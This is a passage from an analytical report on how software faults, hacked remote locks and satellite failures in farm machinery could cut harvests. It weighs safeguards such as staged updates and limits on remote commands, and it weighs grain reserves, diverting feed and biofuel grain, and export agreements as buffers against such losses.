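The middle row is close to the current situation. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Wired article saying that Deere's self-repair service had only about a thousand daily users a year after its launch. More farmers would probably use it in an emergency, but they would be learning to reprogram a tractor during planting. Farmers in Brazil and Australia would need similar rights, since both settlements were made under American law.

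Several new American bills would go further and require repair tools to work offline, according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape* (2026). Distributing the tools more widely gives attackers more copies to steal, but a tool that works only through a cable can damage just one machine at a time.

### Updates and remote commands

In a *staged update*, the vendor sends new software to a small group of machines and waits before sending it to the rest. If Deere began with 1% of its connected machines, a fault that disabled the whole group would stop 12,000 machines, which 5,000 technicians could repair in less than half a day. The main drawback is the delay.

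The delay between updating one group of machines and the next has to be long enough for a fault to appear. A tractor that won't start is obvious within hours, but a planter that sets seed too deep may seem normal until the seedlings fail to emerge two weeks later. Testing an update on parked machines in winter reveals almost nothing about how they will plant. Vendors could update planting software in one hemisphere and wait for the crop to come up before updating the other. Security repairs can't wait that long, because attackers can study a released repair to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw in machines that haven't been repaired. Vendors should send security repairs separately from new features, so that an urgent repair changes as little as possible.

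Machines should also be able to *return to an earlier version* of their software. Many phones keep two copies of their operating system and restart with the old one if the new one fails. On a tractor, this would need a little extra memory and could have the machine running again in minutes, without a technician or a connection. If a fault left the machine running but doing the wrong thing, this would help only if somebody noticed. Returning to an earlier version also brings back old security flaws, so vendors sometimes block it. A safer compromise is to allow it only from inside the cab.

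*Limits on remote commands* reduce what an attacker can do after breaking in. Refrigerator controllers that accepted no remote setting above, say, 8°C would have prevented most of the damage in French supermarkets, provided the hackers could not change the limit remotely. A sprayer could reject a dose above the legal maximum, though it would still accept one that is too low.

Vendors need to be able to lock stolen machines, but a daily limit would prevent an attacker from using the same system to lock a million in one night. If the limit were 200 locks a day worldwide, an attacker with full use of the locking system could stop 2,800 machines in two weeks, about 0.2% of Deere's connected fleet. The vendor could still have locked all 27 machines stolen from Melitopol in one day. The vendor would have to enforce the limit on a separate system that needs a second person's approval, because an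 attacker who controlled the main server could remove it.

### Checking advice before acting on it

Farmers can check automated advice against sources that don't depend on the same model, such as a soil test, the range of doses that worked in local trials or the planting dates of neighbours who don't use the service. Software can run some of these checks and require a person's approval when a recommendation falls outside the usual range. This catches a tenfold error in a dose, but probably not a nitrogen dose that is 15% too low.

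Test strips can catch smaller errors. The farmer treats 2% of a field in the usual way and follows the advice on the rest. If the advice is good and raises yields by 4%, the strip reduces the harvest by only 0.08%. If the advice is bad, the strip yields more than the land around it, even when every neighbour has made the same mistake.

Differences in soil can hide a 5% effect on a single farm, so an advisory service or university would have to combine results from a few hundred farms. Most of the evidence would come at harvest, too late to save that crop but in time to prevent a second bad season.

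### Why two vendors may fail together

Buying from several vendors protects the harvest only to the extent that their products fail at different times. In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases.

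The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed.

The programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard; they had not copied one another. Several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Other programs contained quite different mistakes that happened to cause failures in the same unusual cases.

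Using several programs still helped. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed about 37 times in a million, or about one-nineteenth as often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million.

Knight and Leveson studied student programmers working on one small task, so their exact numbers may not apply to tractors. But farm vendors, like the students, all face the same hard cases. The GPS week counter, for example, returns to zero every 1,024 weeks. When it did so in April 2019, receivers from several makers gave the wrong date or stopped working. The counter will reset again in November 2038, when Brazilian farmers are planting soybeans.

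If a breadbasket relies on one vendor with a 0.1% yearly chance of a disabling fault, all its automated farms stop about once in a thousand years. Two independent vendors with the same chance of a fault would both fail in the same year about once in a million years. But if one in ten faults strikes both vendors, they fail together about once in 10,000 years. The second vendor then cuts the risk of a complete stop tenfold, which is well worth having but far less than the thousandfold cut if their faults were independent.

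A buyer choosing a backup should look for differences in the parts most likely to fail. Two tractor brands with different correction satellites, update systems and steering controllers offer real protection, even if they look alike to the driver. Two AI advisers from different companies offer less, because their language models share many errors. A soil test or a long rainfall record is a better check on a language model than a second model is. Diversity also has drawbacks, because a farm with two brands needs two sets of parts and training, and a small vendor may have weaker security than a large one. A region can get most of the benefit if each farm uses one brand and its neighbours use others.

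### Laws and proposals in late 2026

The US Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act would require the government to study cyber threats to food and farming and recommend ways to reduce them. Members of both houses of Congress introduced it in February 2025, and it was in committee by April, according to SecureWorld's *Safeguarding the Food Supply* (2025). MeriTalk's *Cyber for Agriculture* (2024) reports that a House committee included the bill's previous version in its 2024 farm bill, which never became law.

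An early version of the 2026 House farm bill, with similar aims, would have required a risk assessment of the food sector at least every two years and a simulated food emergency every year, according to PolicyRisk's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026*. Negotiators from both houses released an agreed farm bill on 6 December 2026, and Congress had until 11 December to pass it with a year-end funding package (Cameron, 2026, *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*).

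A new law would achieve little without staff to carry it out. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, found that USDA and the Food and Drug Administration had met 11 of their 16 existing duties on the sector's cybersecurity. They had fully met none of the other five, which concern sharing information and preparing for emergencies, and both agencies blamed a lack of staff and money. USDA rejected the two recommendations addressed to it.

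The European Union's NIS2 directive is already in force. It covers medium-sized and large companies that process food industrially or sell it wholesale. They must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, keep backups and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a serious incident. Fines can reach €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive does not cover ordinary farms, but it does cover machinery manufacturers, including tractor makers. Regulating manufacturers is sensible because one manufacturer's precautions protect thousands of farms. Member states were supposed to apply the rules from October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully adopted them.

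A government would not learn from the American bills or NIS2 how much of its harvest depends on one satellite or one update server. The researchers Daigle and Odd propose that Canada find this out by mapping the digital systems its food producers share. They also want the government to set security standards for farm technology vendors, create a centre of expertise and rehearse how essential work would continue when digital systems fail. None of these proposals is government policy.

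If the map showed that three brands use the same correction satellite, a rehearsal would show how many farmers could plant without it. Having a hundred farms switch off their guidance and vendor connections for a day would give a government a much better estimate of that number than any survey could. A detailed map would also help an attacker, so the government should publish totals and keep the names of critical suppliers confidential.

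### Who should pay

If a two-week lockout has a 1% chance of happening each year and would reduce the crop by 5%, a 1,600-acre maize farm that earns about $1.15 million a year would lose an average of about $580 a year. Storing an old planter and maintaining a tractor that the vendor can't lock would probably cost several times as much. The farm would gain far more from this equipment in a season-long failure, when it could sell a full crop at a very high price, but few farmers will spend money every year to prepare for something that may never happen in their lifetime.

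Farmers as a group have even less reason to pay. Suppose a lockout removes 0.4% of the world's grain and, as in the earlier trade example, it takes a 5% price rise to cut consumption by 1%. The price then rises by 2%, and farmers worldwide earn about 1.6% more despite selling 0.4% less grain. The higher price costs buyers about five times the value of the lost grain, and most of that money goes to farmers whose machines kept working.

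Vendors should provide the cheapest safeguards, which are staged updates, a stored earlier version of the software and limits on remote locks. Each has to be designed only once and then protects every machine that supports it. Vendors have some reason to provide them, since a lockout would ruin their reputation, but they would not bear the cost of higher food prices in other countries. Governments could therefore require these features in new machines, as they require brakes and roll bars. Public funding makes more sense for correction signals, because many industries share them. Australia and New Zealand have taken this approach with SouthPAN.

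Crop insurance is one way to reach farmers. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026) reports projected federal spending on it of about $156 billion over ten years. A thousandth of that, roughly $15.6 million a year, would be enough to pay 5,200 farms $3,000 each to spend a day planting without guidance and report what went wrong. American taxpayers would pay for this, although much of the benefit would go to countries that import American grain. Those countries could reasonably contribute, especially to correction satellites and to rehearsals in the regions that feed them.

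## Grain reserves, open trade and emergency foods

Backups on farms protect only against the faults their designers expected, but stored grain can feed people after any harvest failure, whether a bad software update, a drought or a war caused it. Grain that would otherwise go to livestock and fuel plants can also feed people, as long as exporters keep selling.

### What the stocks-to-use ratio leaves out

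The stocks-to-use ratio is the grain in store at the end of a season divided by a year's consumption. In November, FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecast a world ratio of 32.4% for cereals at the end of the 2026/27 seasons, or about 118 days' use. That is comfortable by recent standards, since FAO expected the previous season's ratio to be the highest since 2001. Ali (2026) reports in *Global food prices fall 1.3% in November as maize and sugar prices decline* that FAO raised its forecast of stocks in December to a record 979.9 million tonnes. A 5% loss from a harvest of 3,000 million tonnes would be 150 million tonnes, so these stocks appear to be more than six times what the world would need to cover it.

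Much of this grain could not be released in an emergency. Mills need wheat in their bins, and grain on its way to customers sits in ships, trains and port silos. In the 1970s, FAO estimated this working stock at about 12% of a year's use.

A few countries hold much of the world's grain reserves. An older High Plains Journal article, *Without China, world wheat stocks near 'tight' supply*, reports that the world had enough wheat in stock for 132 days, that China held about 45% of it, and that traders consider 80 days tight. If China used a little under a fifth of the world's wheat, the rest of the world had enough for about 90 days.

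The table adjusts the 2026/27 forecast for all cereals in a similar way, on the assumption that China holds half the stocks and would not sell them.

| Cereals | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| World stocks | 980 |
| Held by China | −490 |
| Working stock in other countries | −280 |
| Left for an emergency | 210 |

The remaining 210 million tonnes would cover a 5% loss once, but not two years in a row. That total also includes India's government stocks and the stranded Russian and Ukrainian wheat. The stranded wheat accounts for much of the 17.2 million tonnes that FAO expected world stocks to gain in 2026/27. The main Ukrainian and Russian ports in the Black Sea region exported less than 0.5 million tonnes of grain in September, compared with 7.8 million a year earlier (Good 2026, *UN Sees Global Wheat Trade Falling as Black Sea Shipments Slump*). Ukraine's wheat stocks alone could rise by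 151% to 13.1 million tonnes (Good, *Global Wheat Stocks Head for Record as Black Sea Shipping Disruptions Persist*).

Importers can learn more from the main exporters' stocks than from the world total. In November 2025 FAO forecast a world stocks-to-use ratio of 23.6% for coarse grains, which include maize and barley, but the major exporters' stocks were only 12.9% of their domestic use and exports combined. That is about 47 days' worth, and much of it is working stock.

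### How long the food would last

Six months is the safer estimate of how long the world's food stocks would last if production stopped. Jehn and colleagues write that they would last just under a year, but the study they cite gives a figure about half as long. That study, *The past and future of food stocks* (Laio, Ridolfi and D'Odorico, 2016), found that the world held an average of about 510,000 kilocalories per person in store between 1961 and 2011. That would last about 175 days at the normal consumption of 2,880 kilocalories a day, or eight months on an emergency ration of 2,100. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) also puts the world's stocks at around six months.

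Even that figure is rough, because FAO records only how much each country's stock of each food changed from year to year. Laio and colleagues added up the changes for 92 foods and assumed that each stock was empty in its lowest year, which probably makes the estimate too low. But they measured stocks at the end of December, when the northern harvest is in and stores are fuller than in spring.

Current cereal stocks give a similar result. The 980 million tonnes in stock come to about 118 kilograms for each of the world's 8.3 billion people, enough for roughly 200 days on the emergency ration. FAO's ratio implies only 118 days because it includes the usual use of grain for livestock and ethanol. Stocks also vary widely by region. In 2011 Africa had about 87 days of stored food per person, while Oceania, which exports much of its grain, had more than two years' worth.

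Wheat stocks also rise and fall sharply within the year. *The World's Wheat Supply*, by Do, Anderson and Brorsen, averaged the five seasons from 2004/05 to 2008/09 and found that the world had 12.7 billion bushels (about 346 million tonnes) at the start of October but only 3.8 billion at the start of May. The world used 1.9 billion bushels a month, so the May stock would have lasted two months. Jehn and colleagues give two to three months. Stocks have grown since 2008/09, so the spring low is probably less severe now. FAO forecast about 329 million tonnes at the end of the 2025/26 seasons, or 41% of a year's use.

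A technical failure would not stop the world's food production, but it would be more dangerous when grain stocks were at their seasonal low. If combines stopped in June or July, when Europe and the United States harvest much of their wheat, wheat stocks would already be close to their lowest.

### What it would cost to cover a 5% loss

Wescombe and colleagues call a food shortage catastrophic once it reaches about 5% of world supply. Wheat prices can be used to estimate the cost of storing the 150 million tonnes needed to cover such a loss. Do and colleagues found that American wheat prices rose by an average of 55 cents a bushel, or about $20 a tonne, between the summer harvest and November in 2002–07. In most years this rise covered storage and interest, so holding a tonne for four or five months cost roughly $20. At that rate, a full year would have cost about $50 a tonne, or around $80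 in today's money.

Storing 150 million tonnes of grain at $80 a tonne would cost $12 billion a year, or about $1.45 for each person in the world. Buying the grain would cost another $24 billion if maize were $4 a bushel. Governments would have to buy it slowly, because 150 million tonnes is about 30% of a year's cereal trade. Spread over ten years, the purchases would add about 3% a year to demand for traded grain.

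The reserve would be hard to justify by its effect on prices alone. Under the earlier rule that the price rises 5% for each 1% cut in consumption, a 5% loss would raise prices by 25%. Buyers would pay roughly $120 billion more for a harvest worth about $480 billion. A reserve that prevented this would cover its storage costs only if such losses occurred about once every ten years, but there has been only one since 1961. Farmers would receive most of the extra $120 billion, so not all of it would be a loss to the world.

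A reserve for the people most at risk of hunger would be much cheaper. People eat about 150 kilograms of cereals a year on average, so covering a 10% shortfall for 500 million people would take 7.5 million tonnes. Storing that would cost about $600 million a year.

### Grain from livestock and fuel

The world grows far more grain than people eat directly. In the 2025/26 season, livestock were expected to eat about 1,090 million tonnes of wheat and coarse grains. García Martínez and colleagues report that American ethanol plants used about 5.2 billion bushels of maize in 2022, or 132 million tonnes. The plants sell roughly 30% of that weight as animal feed, so closing them would free a net 92 million tonnes or so.

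| Measure | Grain freed, million tonnes | Share of a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Feed livestock 5% less grain | 55 | 36% |
| Feed livestock 10% less grain | 109 | 73% |
| Halve American maize ethanol | 46 | 31% |
| Stop American maize ethanol | 92 | 62% |

Feeding livestock 10% less grain and halving American ethanol production would free 155 million tonnes of grain, enough to cover the whole loss without drawing on reserves. People would have less meat, milk and eggs, but the freed grain would provide more calories than they lost. Chickens need about eight calories of feed to produce one calorie of food, and cattle need more than 30.

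High prices would cause some of this change without government action, because farmers keep fewer animals when feed is expensive. García Martínez and colleagues point out that breeding fewer animals would be easier than slaughtering many more at once, since slaughterhouses and cold stores have limited room. Poultry farmers could adjust within weeks by hatching fewer chicks, while cattle farmers would take longer.

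Biofuel responds less to prices because many governments require fuel companies to blend in a fixed amount, even when harvests are poor. García Martínez and colleagues favour mandates that relax automatically when food prices become very high. They call the grain this would free a "virtual stock", which needs no silo and which farmers replace every year. The loss of fuel would be small, since biofuels supply only about 5% as much energy as petroleum fuels in the United States.

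Relaxing the mandate might free less grain than the table suggests. During the 2012 American drought, several state governors asked the Environmental Protection Agency to suspend the country's mandate. The agency refused, partly because it expected refiners to keep buying nearly as much ethanol to raise the octane of their petrol. A government that wanted the maize quickly might have to pay ethanol plants to close for a season, and could agree the price in advance.

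The freed grain would also have to reach the people who needed it. Most of it would be maize in countries that already have plenty of food, and a bakery in Cairo can't make its usual bread from maize. The 164 million tonnes of wheat fed to livestock would be a better substitute, if exporting countries allowed it to be shipped abroad.

### Who should hold the reserves

Private traders store grain cheaply and have good reason to keep it from rotting, but they rarely store it for disasters. If a serious shortage comes once in twenty years, a trader who stored a tonne of maize for that long at $80 a year would spend $1,600, and the price would have to rise by about ten times its normal level to repay the cost. In the 1972–74 crisis, the price of wheat only tripled. The trader might also expect the government to cap prices or ban exports just when the grain became valuable.

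Governments can store grain for a rare emergency because they don't need to make a profit from it. Their record is mixed, especially when they also try to control prices. From 2011, Thailand's government bought rice from farmers at up to 50% above the market price. By 2014 it had about 18 million tonnes in store and had lost more than $15 billion. *Market Monitor* (2025), a monthly report from the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS), warns that long-term schemes to manage prices "have rarely succeeded", though it says temporary measures can moderate price swings in an acute crisis.

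Public stocks can also crowd out private ones. If a government promises to sell grain whenever the price rises by 20%, traders can no longer earn more than that from a shortage, so they store less. A public reserve of 10 million tonnes might then add only 5 million tonnes to the country's total stocks.

These are strong objections to reserves that governments use to hold down everyday prices. They apply much less to a small reserve with a published rule for when to open it, such as when a shortage leaves the poorest households unable to buy enough food. If the government gives the grain to those households instead of selling it to everyone, traders lose few paying customers. The government still has to sell and replace old grain every year or two, or the reserve may be spoiled when it is needed.

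Holding reserves in more countries also seems to help, as it did in Marchand and colleagues' simulations. Laio and colleagues found that food prices tended to be lower when stocks were spread more evenly between countries, with a correlation of 0.41 between inequality in stocks and price. They acknowledge that high prices may cause the inequality instead. Countries with 20% of the world's people held 70% of its food stocks in 1961 and 50% in 2011.

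Neighbouring countries can share a reserve to reduce the cost. In 2012, the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) set up an emergency rice reserve with China, Japan and South Korea, and together they pledged 787,000 tonnes. Most of it stays in the members' own stores until one of them needs it. The reserve has helped after typhoons and floods, but the whole pledge would feed the thirteen countries for only about a day.

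A shared reserve can be small because its members seldom need it in the same year. A small reserve is a poor defence against a common-mode failure, which could leave every member short at once. If a wheat shortage pushed up the price of rice, governments might also be reluctant to release the rice they had pledged. Countries would get better protection by sharing a reserve with partners that rely on different crops and machinery.

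### Agreements to keep exports moving

Reserves can be smaller if importers trust exporters to keep selling, because export bans turn modest losses into large price rises. FAO's *State of Agricultural Commodity Markets explores how best to cope with shocks* finds that trade policy plays a key role in the resilience of food markets. The rules against bans are weak, because the World Trade Organization (WTO) allows a country to stop food exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage and asks it only to consider importers' needs and give notice. In 2022 WTO members agreed not to restrict food that the UN's World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid. This protects people in the worst emergencies, but the programme buys less than 1% of traded cereals. The WTO's agriculture committee was still discussing the needs of poor importing countries in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Members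 review trade trends for farm products, agricultural policies, discuss food security* (2026).

Governments would find it hard to keep a promise never to restrict exports, because their own voters might go hungry. A promise to share losses could be more realistic. In the earlier trade example, country A lost a tenth of its wheat harvest and took the whole loss out of its exports. If it had agreed to cut exports by no more than the percentage its harvest fell, it would have exported 36 million tonnes instead of 30 million. It would have had 10% less wheat to use at home, but much of that reduction could have come out of animal feed.

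The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) tries to prevent export bans by giving governments reliable information. The G20 group of large economies launched it in 2011, after two price crises in four years, and it also helps governments coordinate their policies when markets are uncertain, according to WTO's *Agriculture group meeting weighs trends in global food market trade* (2026). Ten international bodies publish its monthly assessment of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. AMIS holds no grain and cannot stop a country from banning exports.

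The system's record is hard to judge. Several countries restricted exports in 2022 even though they had its reports. In November 2025 FAO reported that restrictions were easing, notably in Argentina, India and Russia, but harvests were at record levels that year, so governments had little reason to restrict exports. AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2026) described in its February feature how food markets had remained stable despite trade disputes, and plentiful grain may again explain much of that stability.

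Better information is most useful when a panic has no basis, as with rice in 2008. If the harvest loss is real, an accurate report may confirm a government's fears. The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) already reports on fertiliser and shipping, so after a technical failure it could add the number of farm machines out of service. Machinery vendors would have to agree in advance to supply that number.

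### Emergency foods after a technical failure

García Martínez and colleagues reviewed ways of feeding people through much worse disasters, such as a nuclear war that dims the sun for years or a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. They count a food source as resilient only if it can feed a large part of the world, keep producing when resources are scarce, and expand before stored food runs out.

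Most of these foods are designed for conditions that a software or satellite fault would not create. Sunlight, soil and rain would be normal, and factories would still have power. The table sorts the main options by how useful they would be in such a fault.

| Option | Problem it mainly solves | Value after a technical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Giving feed and biofuel crops to people | Any grain shortage | High, because the grain already exists |
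| Sowing quick crops on unplanted land | A missed planting season | Moderate, if machines return by midsummer |
| Keeping cattle on grass and crop residues | Lack of feed grain | Moderate, because it frees grain for people |
| Fishing and seaweed | Loss of crops on land | Low, unless the shortage is very large |
| Greenhouses and moving crops to warmer areas | Years of cold and weak sunlight | Very low |
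| Making food from gas, wood or carbon dioxide | Crop failure lasting years | Low for one season, because factories take time to build |

Diverting crops from livestock and fuel to people can help substantially even in the worst disasters. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that diversion, rationing, careful use of stocks and less waste could raise the food available in an extreme nuclear winter from 15% of what people need to 51%. Argentina grows enough crop calories for about 600 million people, but after meat and biofuel production, only enough for about 110 million remains. Offsetting a 5% loss would require only a small part of such diversion.

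*Rapid replanting* could recover part of a crop that machines failed to sow. If a long lockout of farm machines ended in late June with 10 million hectares of American maize land still empty, it would be too late for a good maize crop, but soybeans might still yield about 2 tonnes a hectare. That would give 20 million tonnes of soybeans in place of 110 million tonnes of maize, replacing a little over a fifth of the lost calories. Buckwheat and millet ripen even faster, but few farmers grow them and seed would be scarce.

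Soybean seed could also run short, because planting 10 million hectares would take more than 600,000 tonnes. Many ordinary soybeans in silos would germinate, but patents and contracts bar most American farmers from sowing them. A government could negotiate an emergency licence with the seed companies now and test samples of stored beans each spring, so farmers would know which ones they could plant.
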